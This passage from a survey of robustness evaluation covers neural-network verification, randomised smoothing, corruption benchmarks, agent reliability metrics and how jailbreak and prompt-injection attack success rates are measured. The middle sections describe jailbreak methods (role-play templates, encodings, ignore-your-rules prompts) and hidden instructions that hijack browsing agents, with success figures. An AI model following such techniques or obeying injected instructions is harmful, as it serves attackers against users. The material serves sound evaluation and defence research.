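Size alone does not determine difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their problem set excludes images that simple methods could settle. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is still small next to the language models behind chatbots, for which researchers mostly estimate how often the models fail instead of proving that they can't.

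Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner's only such answer was on a benchmark whose makers had planted counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they penalise a false proof only if some tool produces a counterexample.

A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But the proposers had excluded most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten faulty answers elsewhere. Its 200 results are therefore better treated as unconfirmed. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output their proofs so that other software can check them.

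### Randomised smoothing

Branching and bounding require access to the network's internals, and the work depends on its design. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, which they call the base classifier, and build a smoothed one from it. The smoothed model returns the label that the base model gives most often when they add random noise to the image. The noise is Gaussian, so each colour value shifts by an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). To certify an image, they proceed as follows:

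1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute from the count a lower confidence bound *p* on the label's true probability, using a method that sets the bound too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If *p* is above one half, certify the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

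Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, gives the number of standard deviations from the centre below which a share *p* of the bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16. No change with an L2 size below 1.16 can alter the smoothed model's answer. This radius is more than twice the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

The proof rests on the fact that changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, which may cost the winning label votes. Cohen and colleagues showed that it loses the most when the base model's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. Its share then falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.5 can lower a 99% share to about 91%, and a change of size 1.16 can lower it to 50%, at which point another label could win. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities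 alone.

The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies agree, the best available bound is *p* = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 3.81. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.9, even for a model that gives every image the same label. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 2.2.

More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed model labelled 67% of photographs correctly and had certificates of radius 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 0.5, it labelled 57% correctly and had certificates of radius 2 for 19%. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

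### Certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

Ladner and colleagues include results for several networks from certified training that they describe as state of the art. They gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. The share of images it proved robust is the lower bound on robust accuracy, and adding the share on which it ran out of time gives the upper bound.

| Network | Limit (L-infinity) | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Proved or undecided |
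|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wider one. The wider network could still be more robust, because certified accuracy depends partly on how easy a network is to verify, and the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the wider network's images.

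At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, while the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% clean accuracy. These figures come from different models, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. The certified network would be the more robust of the two only if attacks had missed errors on about half of the images that the leaderboard model still labels correctly. Attacks have missed that much before, mostly on defences that masked their gradients, but this is less likely for an adversarially trained model on a leaderboard whose maintainers invite stronger attacks. The leaderboard model is therefore the better choice for accuracy, and the case for the certified one depends on needing a proof.

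Certified accuracy at this limit has risen slowly, from 32.04% in 2018 to 35.49% in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues found that the oldest training methods, once properly tuned, still compete with the newest at 8/255. They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. When they chose settings on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison. Choosing settings on the test set doesn't invalidate the proofs for those images, but it means the certified accuracy overstates what the model would achieve on new images.

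### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes in its stated set, and these can be very small. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns camera movement in indoor robotics, a realistic source of error, but its examples are shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees. For the sentence classifiers, the proposers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them to lists of numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. The proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence, but not rewordings that fall outside it.

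Certification also assumes that the recorded label is correct. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a model that answers "dog" for every change within the limit receives a certificate even though it is wrong. The limit can also be large enough to change what the image shows, as it was for some attacked CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255. A certificate for such an image proves that the model keeps the old label when it should switch.

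The model in the proof may also differ from the one in use. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an image very close to the boundary can get a different label on a different machine. With randomised smoothing the difference is much larger, because the certificate covers only the smoothed model, not the base network. The smoothed model runs the base network many times for each answer. With 100 noisy copies of each image, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs, and with 10,000 copies on 1%. An attacker can also force it to abstain by choosing a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote almost tied.

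## Attack success rates for language models

Attacks and certificates for image classifiers both depend on a limit on how far an input may change, such as 8/255 for each colour value. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for text. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase with almost no words in common can preserve it, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether two requests mean the same thing. A limit on changes would also rule out most real attacks, since someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot can surround the request with pages of other text.

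Testers collect requests for behaviour that the model's developer forbids, such as help with fraud, and make one or more attempts to get the model to comply with each. The attack success rate is the share of these requests, or sometimes of individual attempts, that a grader counts as successful. A chatbot can refuse, answer vaguely, or give instructions that would never work, and studies draw the line between success and failure in different places.

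### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak rewords or repackages a forbidden request so that the model answers it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they work. Some put the request in a role-play or a ready-made template, some ask for the answer in a structured format, some disguise the text with an encoding or small distortions, and some tell the model to ignore its rules. Across eight models that anyone can download, role-play and templates produced forbidden content in 35.7% of responses and structured formats in 32.8%. The other categories ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The low figure for encodings may not reflect good defences, because a model that can't decode a request will respond harmlessly whatever its safety training.

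Other attacks search for a wording automatically. Some follow gradients, as PGD does with images, and others use a second language model to revise the request after each refusal. Prompt injection, also called hijacking, targets agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, and succeeds if the agent carries them out.

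### One attempt or many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get nine refusals and then an answer. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *K* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

P(at least one success in *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400, although the attack itself does not improve.

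A one-shot rate estimates how often a single try works, which is relevant to a user who asks once and gives up. A best-of-*K* rate counts a goal as met if any of *K* tries works, which is relevant to an attacker who can easily retry. The two rates can differ greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small older model. None of their three graders counted any successes when each request was sent once. With 100 tries per request, a model grader counted at least one success on 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%.

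The formula applies to one goal at a time, and using the average rate across goals overstates the result. Suppose half of the goals can never be met and each attempt at the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average rate is 1%, and putting that into the formula suggests that 90 attempts per goal would meet about 60% of the goals, but they would meet only about 42%. Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar effect. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every scenario had been equally hard, the success rate would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. Testers who care about persistent attackers therefore have to measure the best-of-*K* rate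 directly or estimate *p* for each goal, and they need additional methods to forecast far beyond the number of attempts they made.

### When two rates can be compared

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient-based attack. They concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the figures don't support that conclusion.

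They set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, can sensibly be compared. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

They explain the first condition with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Researchers would still have to ask whether the difference could be due to chance and whether survival is all that matters, but they would be measuring the same outcome in both groups. If they had followed the new patients for only two years, they would miss deaths in the third, so the new treatment could look better even if it did nothing, however many patients they enrolled.

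Huang and colleagues' comparison has the same flaw. Their attack keeps the request's wording and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader. GCG got one response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the intermediate prompts it produces on the way to its final one.

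In a repeat of the experiment with more samples, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. The best-of-49 rate can rise on its own because it also depends on how successes are spread across requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the best-of-49 rate is still 20%, but if every request has a 20% chance on each try, it is nearly 100%.

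They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks on that model, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best had an 88% success rate. The graders differed, so the five-point gap means little, but an attack that needs 50 tries should count as an advance only if it beats plain repetition.

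Studies can use the same name for different quantities. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

The second condition can fail before any attack starts if the requests are not harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, complying with one would clearly break the OpenAI policy behind the category, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A model that gives useful answers to harmless requests gets a worse safety score.

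### The same attacks under different graders

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 50 requests throughout. They graded the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses gives each response a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, checks whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is.

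| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model grader. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase but don't help anyone do harm, so keyword matching was clearly wrong to count them as successes. The disagreement over fictional scenarios is harder to settle, because nobody labelled those responses by hand and the two grading methods may rest on different definitions of success.

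The number of attempts allowed also changed the rankings. On Vicuna, one of the three models, automatic rewriting had a 64% success rate with up to 25 responses per request, and the fictional scenario had 32% with one response. When the team allowed each attack at most five responses, the fictional scenario rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Part of that fall may have come from giving rewriting one starting point instead of five.

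The researchers do not claim that any of these differences is statistically significant. Gaps of 32 and 50 points are larger than chance in the choice of 50 requests would usually produce, but the team ran the full experiment only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The experiment also used only three small models, so it provides little evidence of how these attacks would rank on the strongest current ones. The study provides stronger evidence that the grader and the number of attempts can determine how attacks rank than it does for any particular ranking.

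### How grader errors add up

Even a grader with a low error rate can greatly inflate a best-of-*K* attack success rate. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, and a tester collects 50 outputs for each request, all of them harmless. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, so the tester would report roughly that attack success rate even though the attack never worked.

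False-positive rates can be higher than 2%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) checked six widely used graders against human labels on two sets of outputs. The best, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8% of unsuccessful responses in one set and 3.9% in the other. At 3.9%, the calculation above gives 86%. That is probably an overestimate for most tests, because the second set left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Errors also tend to cluster on particular requests, so fewer requests have a false alarm.

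Attacks that generate many outputs gain the most from an automatic grader's false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that a grader had flagged as harmful and judged 5,205 of them harmless. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, had the highest success rate in one comparison. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged outputs that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction removes false alarms but can't restore successes that the grader missed, since people labelled only flagged outputs.

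The same researchers found that four other graders did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of these outputs. The sample contained only outputs that had already triggered one grader, so it was full of hard cases, and the result is weaker evidence against the graders than it seems. One of the four, the HarmBench classifier, agreed with people on 88.3% of the outputs in Mu's first set, which included refusals.

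For a one-shot rate, the effect of grader error has a simple formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a grader can make equally safe systems look different. In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader correctly classifies 80% of the outputs from each. For the first system, the grader catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%. Testers therefore need the grader's error rates for each system and each attack, not just its overall accuracy.

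Even a grader's measured error rates may not hold for a different set of outputs. Maple and colleagues report that their grader missed 16.4% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A grader with those error rates should report a violation rate of at least 37.9% on average, even for a perfectly safe model, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The grader must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's responses than on the ones people had labelled, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the result. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating their absolute rates as precise.

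### Fixed attacks and determined attackers

A benchmark usually applies a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the model and adjust. Language models therefore need testing with adaptive attacks, as image defences do, and the evidence for this is strong. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model on one group of tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

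Newer models show the same pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with injections adapted over up to 64 attempts per task. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. The fixed injections succeeded less often against GPT-5.5 than against Sonnet 5 (0.49% and 2.05%), but the adapted ones succeeded more often (65.23% and 30.66%).

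Some of these increases come from repetition rather than adaptation. If the fixed rates are accurate, repeating the original injection 64 times would succeed on at most 27% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and at most 73% for Sonnet 5. Adaptation must therefore account for much of GPT-5.5's increase, while repetition alone could explain all of Sonnet 5's.

Testers can also go beyond a fixed list of attacks by letting people attack the models. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 models. The resulting success rates still depend on who took part and how hard they tried.

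A low attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence that a model is safe. If the grader is right about the successes, the rate is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with the same access and more effort. Accuracy under attack also makes a model look safer than it is.

### What a rate can support

An attack success rate is most useful for comparing two versions of a model with the same requests, attacks, number of attempts, settings and grader. Following this principle within a single benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent each model the same 264 requests with and without attacks. The average share of violating responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a 7.57-percentage-point difference that they call the resilience gap. Because the requests and the grader are the same on both sides, some of the grader's errors cancel out, but not all, since attacks also change the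 style of the responses.

The benchmark's previous release reported a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different models, requests, attacks and graders, so the smaller gap in the new release is not evidence that models have become safer. In the new release, three models produced fewer violating responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or answered in a form that the grader misread.

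CAISI tested five hijacking tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57%, and it rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. Neither figure shows how often the dangerous attacks succeeded, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

Developers who compare two versions of a model should keep the result for every request as well as the totals. Suppose an update cuts the number of successful attacks from 53 to 40 out of 264 requests. If 15 attacks that used to work now fail and two that used to fail now work, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 45 attacks stop working and 32 others start working, the totals are the same, but the difference could well be due to chance. In both cases, someone should check a sample of the graded responses from each version by hand, in case the update changed the model's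 style in a way that causes grading errors.

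## Performance under ordinary variation: noise, new data, rewording and repetition

In the attacks described so far, an attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail, but most failures in daily use involve no attacker. Rain blurs the camera lens, a customer phrases a request oddly, or the model gives a different answer when it receives the same input again. Tests of ordinary variation sample such changes instead of searching for the worst one. They estimate how often a model fails in conditions like those of normal use. The hard part is deciding what those conditions are.

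### Corrupted photographs and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test images that software has damaged in 15 ways. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (three kinds of speckle), blur (from poor focus, frosted glass, camera movement and zooming), weather (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness) and digital damage (altered contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, so a model has to label 75 damaged versions of every photograph.

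The main score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption *c*, the tester adds up the model's error rates *E* at the five severities and divides by the same sum for a baseline model, *B*:

CE(*c*) = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*B*₁ + *B*₂ + *B*₃ + *B*₄ + *B*₅)

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, times 100. The baseline, a 2012 network called AlexNet, therefore scores 100. Lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7. SqueezeNet misclassified slightly fewer undamaged photographs than AlexNet (41.8% against 43.5%) but scored 104.4, partly because it made a third more errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed images.

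The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does, so in a plain average the foggy images would dominate. But dividing by the baseline's error also sets how much each corruption counts. Here is an invented case with two corruptions:

| | Error in fog | Error in altered brightness | Plain average | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
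| Baseline | 80% | 40% | 60% | 100 |
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 45% | 75 |
| Model B | 70% | 22% | 46% | 71 |

Model A makes fewer errors overall, but Model B has the better mCE. The baseline makes half as many errors on images with altered brightness as on images with fog, so each point of error on brightness counts twice as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that gets every image wrong, which would turn the mCE into the plain average. That is reasonable if the aim is only to put the corruptions on a common scale, but the table shows that the choice of baseline can change which model ranks higher.

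*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines to process ImageNet-C images. It reports both the plain average and the mCE, which uses AlexNet baseline figures from an earlier paper. Two published mCE scores are comparable only if both teams used the same baseline figures and the same pipeline.

A lower mCE doesn't necessarily mean that corruption does less damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean photographs from its error on corrupted ones before dividing, to measure how much error the corruption adds. By that measure, the networks from AlexNet to ResNet had barely improved. Their error on corrupted photographs fell mainly because their error on all photographs fell.

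The same researchers built a companion test, ImageNet-P, that needs no correct labels. It uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes slightly at each step, for example by sliding one pixel sideways. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's label changes. A model that gives every image the same label would have a flip probability of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

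### New photographs and the accuracy line

Photographs corrupted by software still come from the original test set. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did not try to make the new photographs harder, but models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. WILDS, published in 2021, gathers ten datasets with larger differences between training and test data, of kinds that occur in practice. In one, a model learns to find tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In a second, it identifies animals photographed by cameras in locations that were not in its training data.

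When each model's accuracy on the new test set is plotted against its accuracy on the old one, the points often lie close to a straight line. John Miller and colleagues documented this pattern in 2021 as "accuracy on the line". They found it on several datasets, including the WILDS animal photographs, but it was weaker on the tissue slides. Where the line exists, a tester can predict a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains.

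The line also provides a standard for judging robustness. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure effective robustness, the vertical distance between a model and the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy the line predicts from old data

Suppose models that score 70% on the old test typically score 58% on the new one, and models that score 80% typically score 70%. The line then predicts 64% for a model with 75% on the old test. If that model actually scores 70%, its effective robustness is 6 points. A model with 85% and 76% is better on the new data in absolute terms, but its effective robustness is zero, because it does only as well as its old score predicts. (In practice, researchers first transform the accuracies to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the line straighter.)

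Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to corruption added by software often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts in the data. Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models about as accurate on shifted data as their accuracy on the standard test set would predict. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

### Where the line holds and where it breaks

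Recent evidence supports the general trend, with large exceptions. Hesse and colleagues found that, across their 326 image models, accuracy on ordinary photographs correlates with robustness to sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles. Since they divide each score by clean accuracy, this means that more accurate models tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy. Two comparisons from the study depart from the trend in opposite directions:

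| Models | Clean accuracy | Share kept on corrupted images | Share kept on unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 networks, standard training | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| The same networks, 600-epoch recipe | 80% | 6% | 31% |
| 24 networks, standard training | 81% | 62% | 56% |
| Vision-language models with the same networks | 74% | 60% | 100% |

The 600-epoch recipe passes over the training data 600 times and combines several modern training techniques. It left clean accuracy almost unchanged but cut robustness from 50% to 6%, so a prediction of robustness based on clean accuracy would have been badly wrong. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the networks fitted the training data too closely, though they did not test this. The drop is large enough that another team should repeat the experiment.

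Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, are less accurate on ordinary photographs but lose no accuracy, on average, on the unfamiliar styles. Their training data probably includes sketches and drawings, which would make those styles less unfamiliar, but they also outperform other models trained on similarly large collections.

A good statistical fit can also be misleading. Researchers usually judge the line by R², the share of variation it accounts for. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, describes a case in which a few models with accuracy below 40% made R² fairly high, even though the prediction scores ranked the models poorly. To avoid this, it uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

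A model that does better on one shifted test set than its ordinary accuracy predicts may not do so on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) checks this for language models by measuring accuracy on several shifted test sets, removing the part that ordinary accuracy predicts, and correlating what is left. If that part were left in, almost any two robustness tests would seem to agree, because a generally better model does better on both.

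### Rewording, reordering and reformatting a question

Testers measure how harmless changes in the form of a question affect a language model's performance. They paraphrase the question, shuffle the options of a multiple-choice item, or turn a paragraph into a list. The right answer stays the same, except for its letter when the options move. Testers score each version and can report the average over versions, the gap between the best and worst version, or the share of questions answered correctly in every version.

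As with the five densities of fog, the average can look much better than the strict count, and so can the gap between the best and worst wordings. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five wordings and gets 82, 81, 80, 79 and 78 right. The average is 80 and the gap is only four points, but the 100 wrong answers could be spread one to a question, leaving no question that the model answers correctly in all five wordings.

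In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 165 research tasks that involve browsing and handling files and 26 customer-service tasks. The customer-service set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors and were removed. The team ran each task five times as written and generated five paraphrases of it with GPT-4o. In separate runs, they renamed fields and changed data formats in the agent's tools, or made the tools fail 20% of the time. Most models handled the altered formats and the faults well. Sensitivity to paraphrase varied much more between models, and the newest models showed generally modest improvements.

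The robustness score measures robustness to wording by dividing accuracy on the changed inputs by accuracy on the original ones, with the result capped at 1. The cap biases the score downwards. If wording made no difference, chance would push the ratio above 1 about as often as below, but only the falls would count. If a paraphrase from GPT-4o drops a detail that the task needs, the tested model is also marked down because of an error in the test.

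Chance is a bigger problem in small tests of wording. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, asking them five times in the same words typically gives a gap of about nine points between the best and worst runs. The four-point gap above could then arise even if wording had no effect. To measure the effect of wording, testers also have to repeat the original wording, as Rabanser and colleagues did, and look for variation beyond what repetition produces.

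### The same input twice

A setting called temperature mostly determines how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely next word and give the same answer each time. In practice its answers sometimes vary, because rounding differs slightly with the hardware and with which other requests the server is handling at the same time.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary across identical runs. They ran 12 configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their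 text, and these early differences led to different solutions.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change a model's performance. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A tester who uses zero to get more consistent results is estimating the performance of a configuration that users may never run.

Many papers run each system once and report a gain of two or three points, which is within this noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that it takes about 9 runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

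### Two models that both average 80%

Two models can have the same average score but differ greatly in reliability. One might always solve the same 80% of tasks and fail the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A test with only one attempt per task cannot distinguish them.

Agent researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, the same measure as the best-of-*K* rate in attack testing. Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which is *p*^*k* for a task that succeeds with probability *p* each time. Both are averaged over tasks.

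| Measure | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least half the time | 80% | 100% |
| Tasks solved at least 90% of the time | 80% | 0% |

Which model is better depends on the use. The erratic model suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes the tests. An airline whose agent issues refunds without review should choose the steady model and find out which tasks that model always fails.

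*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that raising an agent's observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^*k* on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on a task, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 22%, whereas 0.8^5 gives 33%. As with attack rates, testers have to do the calculation for each task before averaging, or the steady model would get 33% as well.

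### Cover@τ

The last two rows of the table are examples of Cover@τ (tau), which Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define as the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. With *p*ᵢ for the success probability on problem *i* and *T* problems,

Cover@τ = (1/*T*) Σᵢ **1**[*p*ᵢ ≥ τ]

A plot of this share against τ shows the whole range, from problems the model sometimes solves to those it solves nearly every time. The area under the curve equals the average success rate, so it is the same for the steady and erratic models.

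Dragoi and colleagues also proved that pass@*k* is a weighted average of the Cover@τ curve, with weight *k*(1 − τ)^(*k*−1) at each τ. For *k* = 20, half of the weight falls on values of τ below about 3.4%, so pass@20 mostly reflects whether a model can solve a problem at all. Pass^20 is also a weighted average of the curve, but half of its weight falls on values of τ above 96.6%.

Emphasizing rare successes is a problem when guessing can work. One of the test sets, on probability, has only 30 different answers. A model that picked one of them at random on each of 100 tries would be right at least once about 97% of the time.

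Rankings can change with τ. Dragoi and colleagues trained a small model with several reinforcement-learning methods and tested it on integration problems. One method, GRPO, had the highest average success, 59.66% against 57.94% for another, PPO. But at τ = 0.8, PPO was ahead by 55.67% to 48.67%.

Cover@τ needs many runs per problem. With only ten runs and a threshold of 0.8, a problem that the model solves with a true probability of 0.8 will wrongly fall below the threshold about 32% of the time, and one with a true probability of 0.7 will wrongly meet it about 38% of the time.

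### How repeatable current agents are

Recent models differ most when a task has to succeed every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Software checks whether the company's database ends in the required state, so an agent fails if it tells the customer a refund went through without issuing it.

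Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of attempts and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, on 57.37%, a gap of 9 points. Their pass^20 scores were 47.53% and 17.60%, a gap of 30 points. If all tasks had been equally hard for Opus 5, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it is closer to the steady type and almost always completes a large group of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to the erratic type, because it solved 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but 10.93% every time. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can also differ between runs.

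An agent's average score can stay stable across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times and got an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found that between 18% and 46% of 108 professional tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five identical runs. They sensibly excluded runs that ended because credit ran out or the environment crashed, since the agent did not cause those failures.

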